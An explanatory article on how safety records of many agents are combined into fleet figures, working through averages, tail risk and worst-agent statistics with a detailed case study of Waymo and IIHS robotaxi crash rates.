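# Measuring the safety of many agents: averages, worst cases and distributions

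## What gets combined when many agents share one safety figure?

A fleet safety figure is a number that describes the safety of many machines or programs, such as crashes per million miles for a robotaxi company, injuries per 200,000 working hours for a warehouse, or harmful outputs per thousand runs for an AI model. An agent here is one unit that acts, whether a vehicle, a robot, a learned policy in a simulation or a running copy of an AI model. A fleet is a set of agents that share one report and often the same software. An aggregate is the rule that combines their safety records into one figure or a few.

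The average is the most familiar aggregate, but there are many others. *An overview of quantitative risk measures for loss of life*, a survey that draws mainly on Dutch practice, summarises about 25 risk measures. Two measures can rank the same pair of fleets in opposite orders even when both are calculated correctly.

### Four choices behind one figure

Before calculating anything, someone has to settle what counts as harm, what the unit is, how to measure exposure and which aggregate to apply.

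A hard stop, a scraped bumper, a broken arm and a death could each count as harm from a robotaxi. Haugen and Rausand, in *How to measure Risk?*, lecture slides from the Norwegian university NTNU, distinguish measures by the stage of the accident sequence they count, such as trains passing a red signal, aircraft crashing or people dying. Counting early events gives more data, because near misses outnumber deaths, but estimating deaths from them requires a guess about how many near misses there are for each death. One event can also do several kinds of damage. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, gives the example of a fire or explosion that costs $100,000, injures two people, pollutes the surroundings and embarrasses the company. Combining these into one figure means leaving out some of the damage or putting a price on it.

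The unit is whatever the records list separately, such as a vehicle, a mile, a run of a program, a street or a person. Records organized by vehicle can reveal an unsafe vehicle but hide an unsafe junction, because the junction's crashes are spread across all the vehicles that pass through it. Counting by person instead of by machine changes the figure again. Haugen and Rausand give an example for American roads, with 15 million accidents a year and one death for every 300 accidents. That makes 50,000 deaths a year, or 25 for every 100,000 people in an assumed population of 200 million. A transport ministry would naturally use the total, while someone deciding whether to drive would use the rate. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, part of an online engineering textbook, links the individual view to fairness in how harm is distributed across a population, and the societal view to the total effect.

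Exposure is the amount of activity over which harm could occur. Changing the measure of exposure often only rescales the figure. Haugen and Rausand list 5.0 deaths per 100 million working hours for construction in the Nordic countries in the 1980s. At 2,000 hours a year, the same risk is one death per 10,000 workers a year, or 0.01 deaths per 200,000 hours. But two measures of exposure can show opposite trends when the ratio between them changes. Kunreuther and Slovic (1997), in *Science, Values, and Risk*, repeat a case from Wilson and Crouch in which coal mines between 1950 and 1970 became much safer in accidental deaths per ton of coal, but marginally more dangerous in accidental deaths per employee. The rate per ton is relevant to a country that needs a given amount of coal, and the rate per employee to a union leader. The same could happen with a robotaxi fleet. If each car drives twice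 as far as last year and crashes 40% less often per mile, crashes per car rise by 20%.

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, define a risk metric as a mapping from a random cost to a single real number, and most of the aggregates below fit this definition. Agent i (one of N) has a chance pᵢ of a serious incident in a year, a record of xᵢ incidents and an exposure of eᵢ. L is the fleet's total loss over the year, and Q(u) is the quantile of L at level u.

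| Aggregate | In words | In notation |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet average | Total incidents divided by total exposure, so that busier agents and places count for more | Σxᵢ / Σeᵢ |
| Fleet risk | The total harm to expect from the whole fleet over a period | E[L] |
| Worst-agent risk | The highest risk of any single agent | max over i of pᵢ |
| Quantile (value at risk) | The level that losses stay at or below with a stated probability u, such as 99% | Q(u) = smallest z with P(L ≤ z) ≥ u |
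| Tail average (conditional value at risk, expected shortfall) | The mean loss in the worst stated share of outcomes, such as the worst 1% | 1/(1 − u) × the integral of Q(v) from v = u to v = 1 |
| Exceedance curve (F-N curve, when size is the number of deaths) | How often events of at least each size occur | F(n) = yearly frequency of events of size ≥ n |
| Individual risk | The chance of harm to one person, per hour, flight or year | P(person j suffers harm in the period) |
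| Per-agent guarantee | A limit that every single agent must satisfy | pᵢ ≤ δ for every i |
| Joint guarantee | A limit on the chance that any agent in the group fails | P(at least one agent fails) ≤ δ |

The two guarantees differ from the rest in that they return a pass or a fail, with the limit δ fixed in advance.

### Risk as a list of scenarios

The standard explanation of why one number is not enough comes from engineers who assessed nuclear plants. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) start from three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each set of answers forms a triplet of a scenario s, its probability p and its damage x. They define risk as the whole set of triplets, {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}.

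To draw the risk, Kaplan and Garrick sort the scenarios from least to most damaging and add up the probabilities, starting with the most damaging. This gives the chance of damage at least as bad as each scenario's, and plotting that chance against the damage produces a risk curve, which is the exceedance curve in the table. The usual formula, probability times consequence, reduces the curve to its mean. Kaplan and Garrick object that this equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance, and write that "a single number is not a big enough concept" for risk. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* likewise objects that the expected value doesn't show whether the risk comes from many scenarios with small consequences or a few improbable ones with large consequences.

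Kaplan and Garrick say that even one curve is not enough, because the analyst is unsure where it lies. They want a family of curves, each with a degree of confidence attached. A reader can then pick a level of damage and find, for example, a frequency that the analyst is 90% confident is not exceeded. They also add an entry to the list for scenarios that nobody has thought of, and estimate its probability from the fact that no such scenario has happened yet. For a fleet with common software, this entry includes undiscovered bugs.

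*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) ranks such descriptions by how much knowledge they require. The lowest level only names the hazard. The next levels are, in order, a worst case for the whole population, plausible upper bounds for the groups most exposed, a best estimate such as a mean, a full risk curve, and a family of curves. The worst case ranks below the mean because an analyst can state the most damage a fleet could do without knowing how likely it is.

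Someone still has to choose an aggregate, because two risk curves can cross, and then neither risk is simply bigger. A regulator who must approve one design and reject another needs a rule for trading likelihood against damage, and *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems* (2026) argues that the triplets do not contain one. Kaplan and Garrick accept that a utility function, which weights each level of damage by how bad it is, can reduce a family of curves to one number, but they warn that this causes "a great loss of information". Anyone using an aggregate therefore needs to know what information it discards and whether the decision depended on it.

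### Three fleets with the same average

Consider three fleets of 1,000 agents, each with one serious incident to expect in a year.

In fleet A, each of the 1,000 agents has a 0.1% chance of an incident in a year, and the agents fail independently of one another. In fleet B, ten agents have a 10% chance each, also independently, and the other 990 have none. In fleet C, all the agents run software with the same fault, which has a 0.1% chance of occurring in a year and makes all 1,000 fail at once when it does.

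The expected number of incidents is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 for fleet A, 10 × 0.1 = 1 for fleet B and 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 for fleet C. If all the agents do the same amount of work, the fleets also have the same average, one incident per thousand agent-years.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B | Fleet C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected incidents per year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Incidents per agent-year | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
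| Worst-agent risk | 0.1% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Chance of at least one incident in the year | about 63% | about 65% | 0.1% |

The last row needs a derivation. An agent with a yearly risk of p gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p. If the agents fail independently, the chance that all N get through is the product of their separate chances, (1 − p)^N. At least one incident is the opposite of no incident, so its probability is

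1 − (1 − p)^N.

For fleet A that is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63.2%. For fleet B only the ten risky agents matter, so it is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65.1%.

A US military reliability handbook on the US Navy's NAVSEA website traces the survival half of this formula to Wernher von Braun's V-1 missile team in the Second World War. Eric Pieruschka reasoned that if one element survives with probability 1/x, then n identical elements all survive with probability (1/x)^n. Engineers call the rule Lusser's law, after Robert Lusser, and apply it to series systems, which fail as soon as any part does. Calculating the chance of at least one incident treats a fleet of agents as a series system, because one incident in any agent counts as a failure of the whole fleet.

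When risks differ between agents, the probability of at least one incident is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N). For a given expected total, this probability is lowest when all the agents share the risk equally, which is why it is slightly higher for fleet B than for fleet A. The gap is so small that someone who knew only whether each year had an incident would struggle to tell a fleet with ten dangerous agents from a fleet with none.

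All of this depends on the agents failing independently, as the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, notes for series models generally. In Fleet C, the agents share a single chance of failing, so they all fail together or not at all. Putting p = 0.1% and N = 1,000 into the formula would again give 63%, more than six hundred times the true figure, because the formula counts 1,000 separate chances. Fleet C should average about a thousand years between failures, but each failure would cause a thousand incidents at once.

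Fleets A and C pass a rule that no agent's risk may exceed 1% a year, but fleet B fails it. Only fleet C passes a rule that the chance of any incident must stay below 5% a year. Fleet C therefore passes both rules, even though it can lose every agent in an afternoon. Seeing that danger requires a sufficiently extreme quantile, a tail average or the whole curve. Whether the danger should count against fleet C is partly a question of values. Kunreuther and Slovic ask whether 50 deaths in separate car accidents are equivalent to 50 deaths in one plane crash. Someone who answers yes has no reason, on expected harm alone, to prefer fleet A to fleet C.

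### The worst agent and the worst situation

In this field, "worst case" can mean either the most dangerous agent in the fleet or the most dangerous situation that any agent could meet.

Worst-agent risk is the highest of the agents' individual risks, each averaged over everything the agent meets in a year, common and rare. The risk in the worst situation is the highest risk a given agent poses in any one situation. Suppose the cars in fleet A are perfectly safe except when a child runs out from behind a parked truck into low sun. Each car has a 1% chance of meeting that situation in a year, and a 10% chance of hitting the child if it does. Each car's yearly risk is 1% × 10% = 0.1%, so worst-agent risk is 0.1%, but the risk in the worst situation is 10%. If the cars are identical copies on similar routes, searching for the worst car will never reveal the problem.

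Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, look for the worst situation in this sense. They hold a language model fixed and estimate, for each query, the probability that it draws out a given harmful behaviour. They call the highest of these probabilities the worst-query risk. They also calculate an aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour, using the same product formula as for a fleet of unequal agents. The two risks can be very different. If each of 10,000 queries has a 0.01% chance of a harmful answer, the worst-query risk looks negligible, but the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

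Safety engineers more often rank situations by damage than by probability. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, define the worst-case accident scenario as the one with the highest consequence that is physically possible, however unlikely. Their worst credible scenario is the most damaging one that an analyst still finds plausible. The second definition is useful because, as Majumdar and Pavone remark, a self-driving car whose goal was never to crash would never leave the garage. They also imagine a Robot Certification Agency that makes owners deposit enough money to cover a robot's possible costs. If each incident cost $1 million, an agency that used expected cost would require $1 million from each of the three fleets. An agency that used the worst possible outcome would require $1 billion each from fleets A and C, although fleet A's worst outcome has a probability of 1 in 10^3000. It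 would require only $10 million from fleet B, which has the worst agents of the three, because no more than ten of them can fail.

The distinction also matters for deciding how to fix the problem. Ten cars in fleet B might have a 10% risk because their brakes are bad, or because the operator sends them through a dangerous junction every day. The yearly figures would be the same in both cases. Withdrawing the ten cars removes the risk if the brakes are the cause, but if the junction is the cause, replacement cars sent along the same route will have the same risk.

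## What does a robotaxi fleet's average crash rate show and hide?

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities and publishes its crashes and mileage. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. Waymo reports a rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% lower than the 3.77 it gives for human drivers in the same places. Both rates are fleet averages. Calculating them requires several decisions that the 82% figure doesn't show, and at least one changes that figure by more than the statistical error does.

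### From crash reports to a rate

Waymo takes its crash data from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Until 2025, those reports had to cover almost any physical contact. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Human drivers seldom report such minor bumps to the police, so a raw count would make the robotaxis look far worse than they are. Waymo therefore concentrates on outcomes that both its own reports and police records capture fairly well: an injury to anyone in the crash, an airbag going off, or a serious injury or death. It counts these crashes regardless of who was at fault or whether the injured person was in the Waymo car.

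A crash rate also depends on whether it counts crashes or crashed vehicles. US police recorded 5.93 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.53 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That makes 1.9 crashes, but 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A robotaxi company divides its own cars' crashes by those cars' miles, so the second figure is the right comparison. Using the first would make a fleet that drives exactly like people appear to crash about 1.8 times as often as they do.

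The human benchmark comes from police records and state mileage data, but NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo therefore multiplies the human injury crash rate by 1 / (1 − 0.32) = 1.47 to account for the missing crashes. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.57 instead of 3.77, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The 32% is a national estimate from several sources, and Waymo acknowledges that the true share may differ from city to city and that its uncertainty is hard to calculate. The airbag figures are a useful check because Waymo applies no correction to them and still finds 82% fewer crashes (0.29 per million miles against 1.61).

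Crash rates also depend on where the cars drive. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider Only Crash Rates by Crash Type*, matched the human benchmarks to the vehicle types, road types and locations of Waymo's service. Waymo divides the map into small cells and weights the human crash rate in each cell by the share of its own miles driven there. Matching by county is not enough, because dense districts usually have more crashes per mile than quiet ones and a taxi spends more of its time in them. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day in the same way because the public mileage data are annual averages.

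The last step is to calculate a confidence interval. Waymo treats crashes as a Poisson process, in which events arrive independently at a steady average rate. A rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million miles implies about 182 crashes, and an exact 95% Poisson interval around 182 runs from roughly 157 to 210. That is 0.58 to 0.78 crashes per million miles, or 79% to 85% below the benchmark if the benchmark is exact. The width of the interval depends almost entirely on the number of robotaxi crashes. In Waymo's illustration, once the human benchmark covers more than 100 million miles, further human miles hardly narrow the interval. The independence assumption is less plausible for a fleet that shares software than for separate human drivers.

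The counts are very small for rarer outcomes. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than the human benchmark predicts, or about three instead of 58. In Atlanta the reported reduction is 100%, but the benchmark predicts only 1.9 such crashes there, so human drivers would have about a 15% chance of having none over the same distance.

### One percentage from five cities

Waymo also publishes injury figures for each city. The final column below multiplies the miles by the human benchmark to show how many injury crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance.

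| | Miles (millions) | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | Crashes expected of humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 180 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 553 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 167 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 68 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | 56 |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 1,024 |

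In release notes for the data, Waymo (2025) calls the pooled result "mileage blended", meaning that each city's crash rate is weighted by the miles driven there. Multiplying each city's miles by its Waymo rate and adding the results gives 182 crashes, or 0.67 per million miles. The same calculation with the benchmark rates gives 1,024 crashes, or 3.77 per million miles. The difference matches, to within rounding, the 841 avoided injury crashes that Waymo reports.

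The pooled percentage reduction weights each city by the crashes expected of human drivers there, rather than by miles as the pooled rates do. San Francisco therefore has 54% of the weight with only 30% of the miles, and leaving it out lowers the reduction from 82% to 73%. Weighting the five cities equally gives 84% if the rates are averaged first (0.68 for robotaxis against 4.17 for humans), and 80% if the five percentages are averaged. The choice of weights matters little here because the reduction is large in every city. But a Los Angeles resident who reads "82% fewer" should know that the figure depends more on San Francisco than on Los Angeles.

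Each city's share of the miles also changes over time. By the end of March 2026, Waymo had driven 220.6 million miles, 37% of them in Phoenix. Phoenix supplied 23% of the 50.7 million miles added by the end of June, while San Francisco and Los Angeles supplied 30% each. If every city had kept the rate in the table throughout, the fleet's average would have been 0.67 up to the end of March and 0.70 in the following quarter, a rise of about 4% even though no city had become more dangerous.

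Freeways will change the mix of driving again. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets, and the company has so far driven only limited miles on freeways. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) already provides separate human benchmarks for surface streets and freeways, so that moving onto freeways does not by itself change a fleet's average.

### Simpson's paradox

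A large enough difference in the mix of driving can reverse a comparison. In Simpson's paradox, one group does better than another in every category but worse in the total. For example, human drivers in an invented city do most of their driving in the suburbs, while a robotaxi fleet does half of its driving there.

| | Human miles (millions) | Human crashes | Human rate | Robotaxi miles (millions) | Robotaxi crashes | Robotaxi rate |
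|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downtown | 10 | 100 | 10 | 5 | 40 | 8 |
| Suburbs | 90 | 180 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 280 | 2.8 | 10 | 45 | 4.5 |

The robotaxis crash 20% less often than human drivers downtown and 50% less often in the suburbs, yet 61% more often overall. This is because they do half their driving downtown, where everyone crashes more, while humans do only a tenth of theirs there.

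The paradox can also make a fleet look safer than it is. If the robotaxis' crash rates were 20% higher than humans' in both areas but they drove only in the suburbs, their overall rate would be 2.4 per million miles, 14% lower than the human average of 2.8.

Waymo corrects for this with a location adjustment, estimating how often humans would crash if they drove where the fleet drives. In the invented city, human drivers who split their miles evenly between the two areas would have 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 crashes per million miles, so the robotaxis' rate of 4.5 is 25% lower. This method works only for differences that someone has measured for both humans and robotaxis. If the fleet also drove more at night than humans do, the adjusted figure could still be misleading.

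### Why San Francisco comes out both best and worst

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' accounts of their crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. This approach avoided any estimate of unreported human crashes. They started with 1,692 federal records, which came to 977 incidents after they removed duplicates. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash, and two with missing narratives, which left 736. They judged that 22% of these were, or might be, worth reporting to the police.

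Of that group, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which drove about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Their rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% interval: 60% to 75%). IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports rates 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. These city results differ greatly from Waymo's. San Francisco has the largest reduction of any city in Waymo's data but the smallest among the three larger deployments in the IIHS data.

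Part of the gap arises because the 35% covers crashes of every severity that a person might report. Teoh and colleagues also give rates for injury crashes alone. In San Francisco, these are 0.31 for Waymo and 1.27 for humans, a reduction of 76%. The reductions in Phoenix (81%) and Los Angeles (77%) are similar, but the Waymo rates are based on only seven injury crashes in Phoenix, five in San Francisco and two in Los Angeles.

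Most of what remains comes from the human benchmark. Waymo's benchmarks include the correction for unreported crashes, and the IIHS rates don't. Multiplying Waymo's figures by 0.68 removes the correction and makes the two roughly comparable:

| | IIHS human injury rate | Waymo benchmark without the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 1.69 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 4.56 |

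In Phoenix and Los Angeles the two methods nearly agree. In San Francisco, Waymo's estimate of the human crash rate is 3.6 times that of IIHS, probably because IIHS used the whole San Francisco urbanized area, which includes Oakland and other surrounding places, whereas Waymo's cars at that time kept roughly to San Francisco itself. Waymo's method also gives more weight to the streets its taxis use most. Teoh and colleagues defend the wider area as a reasonable and easily defined comparison. For a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a human driver for the same city trip, though, Waymo's narrower benchmark is more relevant, and the 35% probably understates the difference.

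About four fifths of Waymo's San Francisco miles came after the IIHS study ended, so the two sets of figures also cover partly different software and service areas.

The human crash rates used for comparison are also uncertain. Official mileage for the San Francisco area rose by 29% between 2023 and 2024, while Phoenix's fell by 18%. Teoh and colleagues suspect an error or a change in reporting, although the overall result changed little in their checks. The rise in mileage lowered San Francisco's human crash rate from 2.72 to 2.03 in 2024, the year when Waymo did most of its driving there. Arizona also asks drivers to report damage above $300, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, which probably raises Phoenix's human crash rate by adding more minor crashes.

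Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than the human rate, but the difference is almost meaningless because it is based on only two crashes. Waymo drove 555,000 miles there, and at the human rate there would have been 1.9 crashes over that distance. With one crash, Waymo's rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate, and with three it would have been 55% higher.

The IIHS total could in principle be distorted by Simpson's paradox, because humans and Waymo divide their miles differently among the cities. Los Angeles accounts for 41% of the human miles and 10% of Waymo's. Applying each city's human crash rate to Waymo's miles changes the 68% reduction to 67%, and matching by year as well as city gives 69%, so the mix of cities barely affected the result. Weighting the cities equally would be a poor choice, because Austin's rate, based on two crashes, would count as much as the rate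 from 28 million miles in Phoenix, and the reduction would fall to about 45%.

The available data can't correct for some differences between robotaxi and human driving. Teoh and colleagues found that 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. They also found that 48% of Waymo's crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% for humans. Without the miles driven in each condition, we can't tell whether the cars are worse at driving in the dark or just do more of it.

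### Crash counts without miles

IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo. The federal rule behind all these data, NHTSA's Standing General Order, requires companies to report crashes in which an automated system was in use at the time or within the preceding 30 seconds, but it doesn't require them to report mileage. NHTSA issued the order in 2021 and amended it later that year, in 2023 and in 2025.

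The omission follows from the order's purpose. NHTSA explains in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, a request to extend the order for three years, that it uses the reports to find possible safety defects and decide which crashes to follow up. An investigator looking for a fault in the braking software can learn a lot from three similar crashes without knowing the mileage, but someone comparing two companies needs it.

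Cruise, the General Motors robotaxi company, stopped driverless operations in October 2023. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 police-reportable crashes of its driverless cars and 64 of Waymo's. Whether Cruise was safer than Waymo depends on how many miles its cars drove. The robotaxi company Zoox had ten such crashes, all or nearly all with a human driver on board. Ten crashes over one million miles would be a rate well above the human average in the IIHS study, and ten over ten million miles would be well below it.

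As of July 2026, Waymo was the only major robotaxi operator to voluntarily publish its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*, so outsiders could not calculate comparable crash rates for Zoox or Tesla. IIHS wants NHTSA to require operators to report monthly miles by location, with separate totals for driving with and without a human supervisor. Waymo supports stronger reporting requirements, and the industry's trade association has proposed a national data repository, but Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) describes the legislation in Congress as stalled.

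The order's crash counts aren't consistent over time either. Since June 2025, companies no longer have to report every minor contact. According to NHTSA's summary of the current rules, they must report any crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag, requires a tow or in which a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user is struck. They must also report crashes with more than $1,000 of expected damage, and those in which the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle. The change brings the data closer to police records, but a drop in reported crashes after that date may reflect the new rule rather than safer driving. Going by NHTSA's summary, a gentle rear-end bump might not be reportable if a robotaxi passenger complains of neck pain but doesn't go to hospital. Waymo, however, states on its page that companies must report every alleged injury.

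### The case for the average

Despite these complications, the average is still the best starting point for a fleet like this because it needs less data than most alternatives. Waymo's 182 injury crashes are enough to estimate the pooled rate to within about 15% either way, but with only seven crashes in Atlanta, the rate there could be anywhere between about 0.33 and 1.67 per million miles. Splitting the fleet further, by car or by street, would widen the intervals even more.

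Multiplying an average crash rate by miles driven gives a number of crashes, so a city can estimate what would happen if robotaxis replaced some of its traffic. Teoh and colleagues point out that the benefit could shrink or reverse if robotaxis put more traffic on the road. On Waymo's injury figures, replacing a million human miles prevents 3.10 crashes, and adding a million robotaxi miles adds 0.67. Robotaxis would therefore need to add about 4.6 new miles for every mile they replaced before the benefit disappeared. A city couldn't calculate this from the worst car's risk or from a pass mark for each car.

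A rate also lets us compare fleets of different sizes, or a fleet with the human drivers it might replace. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and the lawyer William Widen accept that beating human drivers on average is necessary, but argue in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024) that it isn't sufficient. They add that the human baseline is harder to define than it sounds. In Pennsylvania, for example, the death rate per mile differs about fivefold between the safest and most dangerous types of road. They also describe a "risk subsidy", in which a new car with automatic emergency braking might have fewer crashes than the average, older car on the road, even if its self-driving software made it more dangerous than the same car driven by a person.

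The objection is a good one, but for Waymo there is a partial answer. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so newer equipment seems to explain very little of the gap. The comparison doesn't show how Waymo would do against sober, attentive drivers, because no public data give the miles they drive.

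### What pooling conceals

Waymo's 82% reduction combines very different results for different kinds of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections are down by 96%, with 15 compared with the benchmark's 404. Front-to-rear injury crashes are down by only 48%, with 88 compared with 169, and they now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. In the IIHS data, the robotaxis were far more often the car in front than the one behind. They ran into the back of another car 91% less often than human drivers did, while other drivers ran into the back of them only 40% less often than into human-driven cars. These figures are more useful than the overall rate to an engineer trying to prevent the remaining injuries.

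Waymo also combines all its driverless miles to date, across many versions of the software, because dividing them would weaken the statistics. The company notes that recent miles dominate the total, but they take time to do so. If the injury rate had doubled in the second quarter of 2026, the cumulative rate would have risen from 0.67 to about 0.80, still 79% below the human benchmark. A regulator who watched only the cumulative percentage below the benchmark would have seen it fall by about three points, despite the doubled injury rate that quarter.

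The federal database has a code for each vehicle, but Waymo's public mileage files list miles by city and map cell, not by car. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a few cars with a bad sensor caused a disproportionate share of the 182 crashes.

Waymo doesn't rely on the average alone when it decides whether to release new software. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) presents the company's safety case, the structured argument that its service is safe enough to operate. It sorts tests of driving behaviour along five dimensions, including "level of aggregation", which separates tests based on a rate and its confidence interval from tests of what the car did in one particular situation. Favarò and colleagues warned that aggregate measures used alone may miss poor performance in single scenarios, and called for both kinds of test.

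The distinction remains in Waymo's more recent approval guidelines but is less prominent. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025; journal version 2026) sets out twelve criteria. One compares predicted collisions per million miles with a human benchmark at each level of severity. Others examine situations with a high potential for injury, or grade each software bug by the worst harm it could plausibly cause. According to the 2025 paper, nobody can yet combine all these risks into a single number, so Waymo's committees weigh them by judgment. No criterion automatically overrides the rest, but single events have blocked releases and restricted services already in operation. The paper gives no numerical targets, so outsiders cannot check how strict the process is.

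When Waymo approves a release, it also sets how many miles the fleet may drive in each city. If it is unsure how well a new release will drive in one city's heavy rain, it can allow fewer miles there until it knows more. This reduces the expected harm and changes each city's share of the miles used to calculate the next published average.

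## Can the worst agent in a fleet be identified?

Every fleet has an agent with the worst record, even when all its agents are equally safe. Suppose 1,000 agents run identical software in identical conditions, and each averages one incident a year over the long run. In any given year, by luck alone, about 370 of them will have no incidents, another 370 will have one, and the unluckiest will probably have five or six. A manager who replaced the unluckiest agent with a fresh copy would gain nothing, because the copy would be just as likely to have incidents the following year.

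### The highest count as a statistic

The highest of n counts is at most k only if every count is at most k. When incidents are independent and each agent's count X follows the same Poisson distribution, Briggs, Song and Prellberg (2009), in *A note on the distribution of the maximum*, give the result as

P(maximum ≤ k) = P(X ≤ k)^n.

With one incident expected per agent, an agent has a 0.99634 probability of having at most four incidents and a 0.99941 probability of having at most five. Raising these to the power of 1,000 gives the probability that all 1,000 agents stay within each limit, which is 2.6% for four and 55% for five. The highest count therefore has a 53% chance of being exactly five and a 37% chance of being six.

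| Equally safe agents | Likeliest highest counts | Chance of one of those two |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 or 3 | 78% |
| 100 | 4 or 5 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 5 or 6 | 89% |
| 1,000,000 | 8 or 9 | 89% |

The maximum grows slowly with the size of the fleet. So a company that published its worst agent's record would appear to become more dangerous as it expanded, and a regulator couldn't fairly compare the worst car in a fleet of 100 with the worst in a fleet of 1,000.

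More data on each agent makes luck less important. If the expected number of incidents were 100 for each of the 1,000 agents, the highest count would be around 133, which is a third above the average instead of five or six times it. Uneven exposure makes luck more important. A robotaxi that has one injury crash in its first 5,000 miles has a rate of 200 per million miles, about 300 times Waymo's fleet average. Agents with the least exposure tend to rank at the top and bottom when agents are ranked by rate.

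### Telling bad agents from unlucky ones

Before looking for bad agents, it makes sense to check whether the records vary more than chance allows. Statisticians call such extra variation overdispersion. If agent i has xᵢ incidents and the fleet average predicts mᵢ for its exposure, the usual test statistic is

D = Σ(xᵢ − mᵢ)² / mᵢ.

When all N agents are equally safe, D should be close to N − 1, with a standard deviation of about √(2(N − 1)). For 1,000 agents, D should be close to 999, with a standard deviation of about 45.

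Now suppose that 100 of the 1,000 agents have an expected rate of four incidents a year and the other 900 have a rate of two thirds of an incident. The average is still one, but D would be about 2,000, far too high to be due to chance. Finding the 100 dangerous agents is harder. About 38 agents would have five or more incidents, and 37 of those would be dangerous, but the other 63 dangerous agents would be missed. Lowering the cutoff to three incidents would catch 76 of the dangerous agents, along with 27 that were merely unlucky. The right cutoff depends on how bad it is to withdraw a good agent compared with leaving a bad one in service.

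Hospitals pose the same problem. According to *Funnel Plots for Indirectly-standardised ratios*, a guide to software for such comparisons, earlier research showed that simply ranking organisations in league tables is a bad idea. The statistician David Spiegelhalter published a paper on an alternative, the funnel plot, in 2005. *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions*, a case study from the REF, Britain's national research assessment, describes how his work helped in comparing NHS trusts.

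A funnel plot of a fleet puts each agent's exposure on the horizontal axis and its rate on the vertical axis. A flat line marks the average, and curved limits on either side show how far chance could plausibly move a rate. For a fleet with an average rate of r, the limits at exposure e are roughly r ± z√(r/e), where z is 1.96 for 95% limits and 3.09 for 99.8% limits. The limits narrow as exposure increases, so an agent with little exposure needs a more extreme rate to stand out. If 1,000 agents were all equally safe, about two would still fall outside the 99.8% limits.

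An agent can fall outside the limits without being defective. In data on emergency readmissions in England, most hospitals fell outside the 99.8% limits, largely because the adjustments for differences between their patients were incomplete. A robotaxi that drives the busiest streets would stand out for a similar reason. An analyst can adjust for the streets, or widen the limits to allow for ordinary differences between agents.

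Shrinkage gives a better estimate of each agent's risk by pulling its observed rate towards the fleet average. The pull is strongest for agents with little data. In the gamma-Poisson model, each agent's incidents follow a Poisson distribution, and the agents' true rates follow a gamma distribution with mean a/b and variance a/b². The estimate for an agent with x incidents over exposure e is

(a + x) / (b + e).

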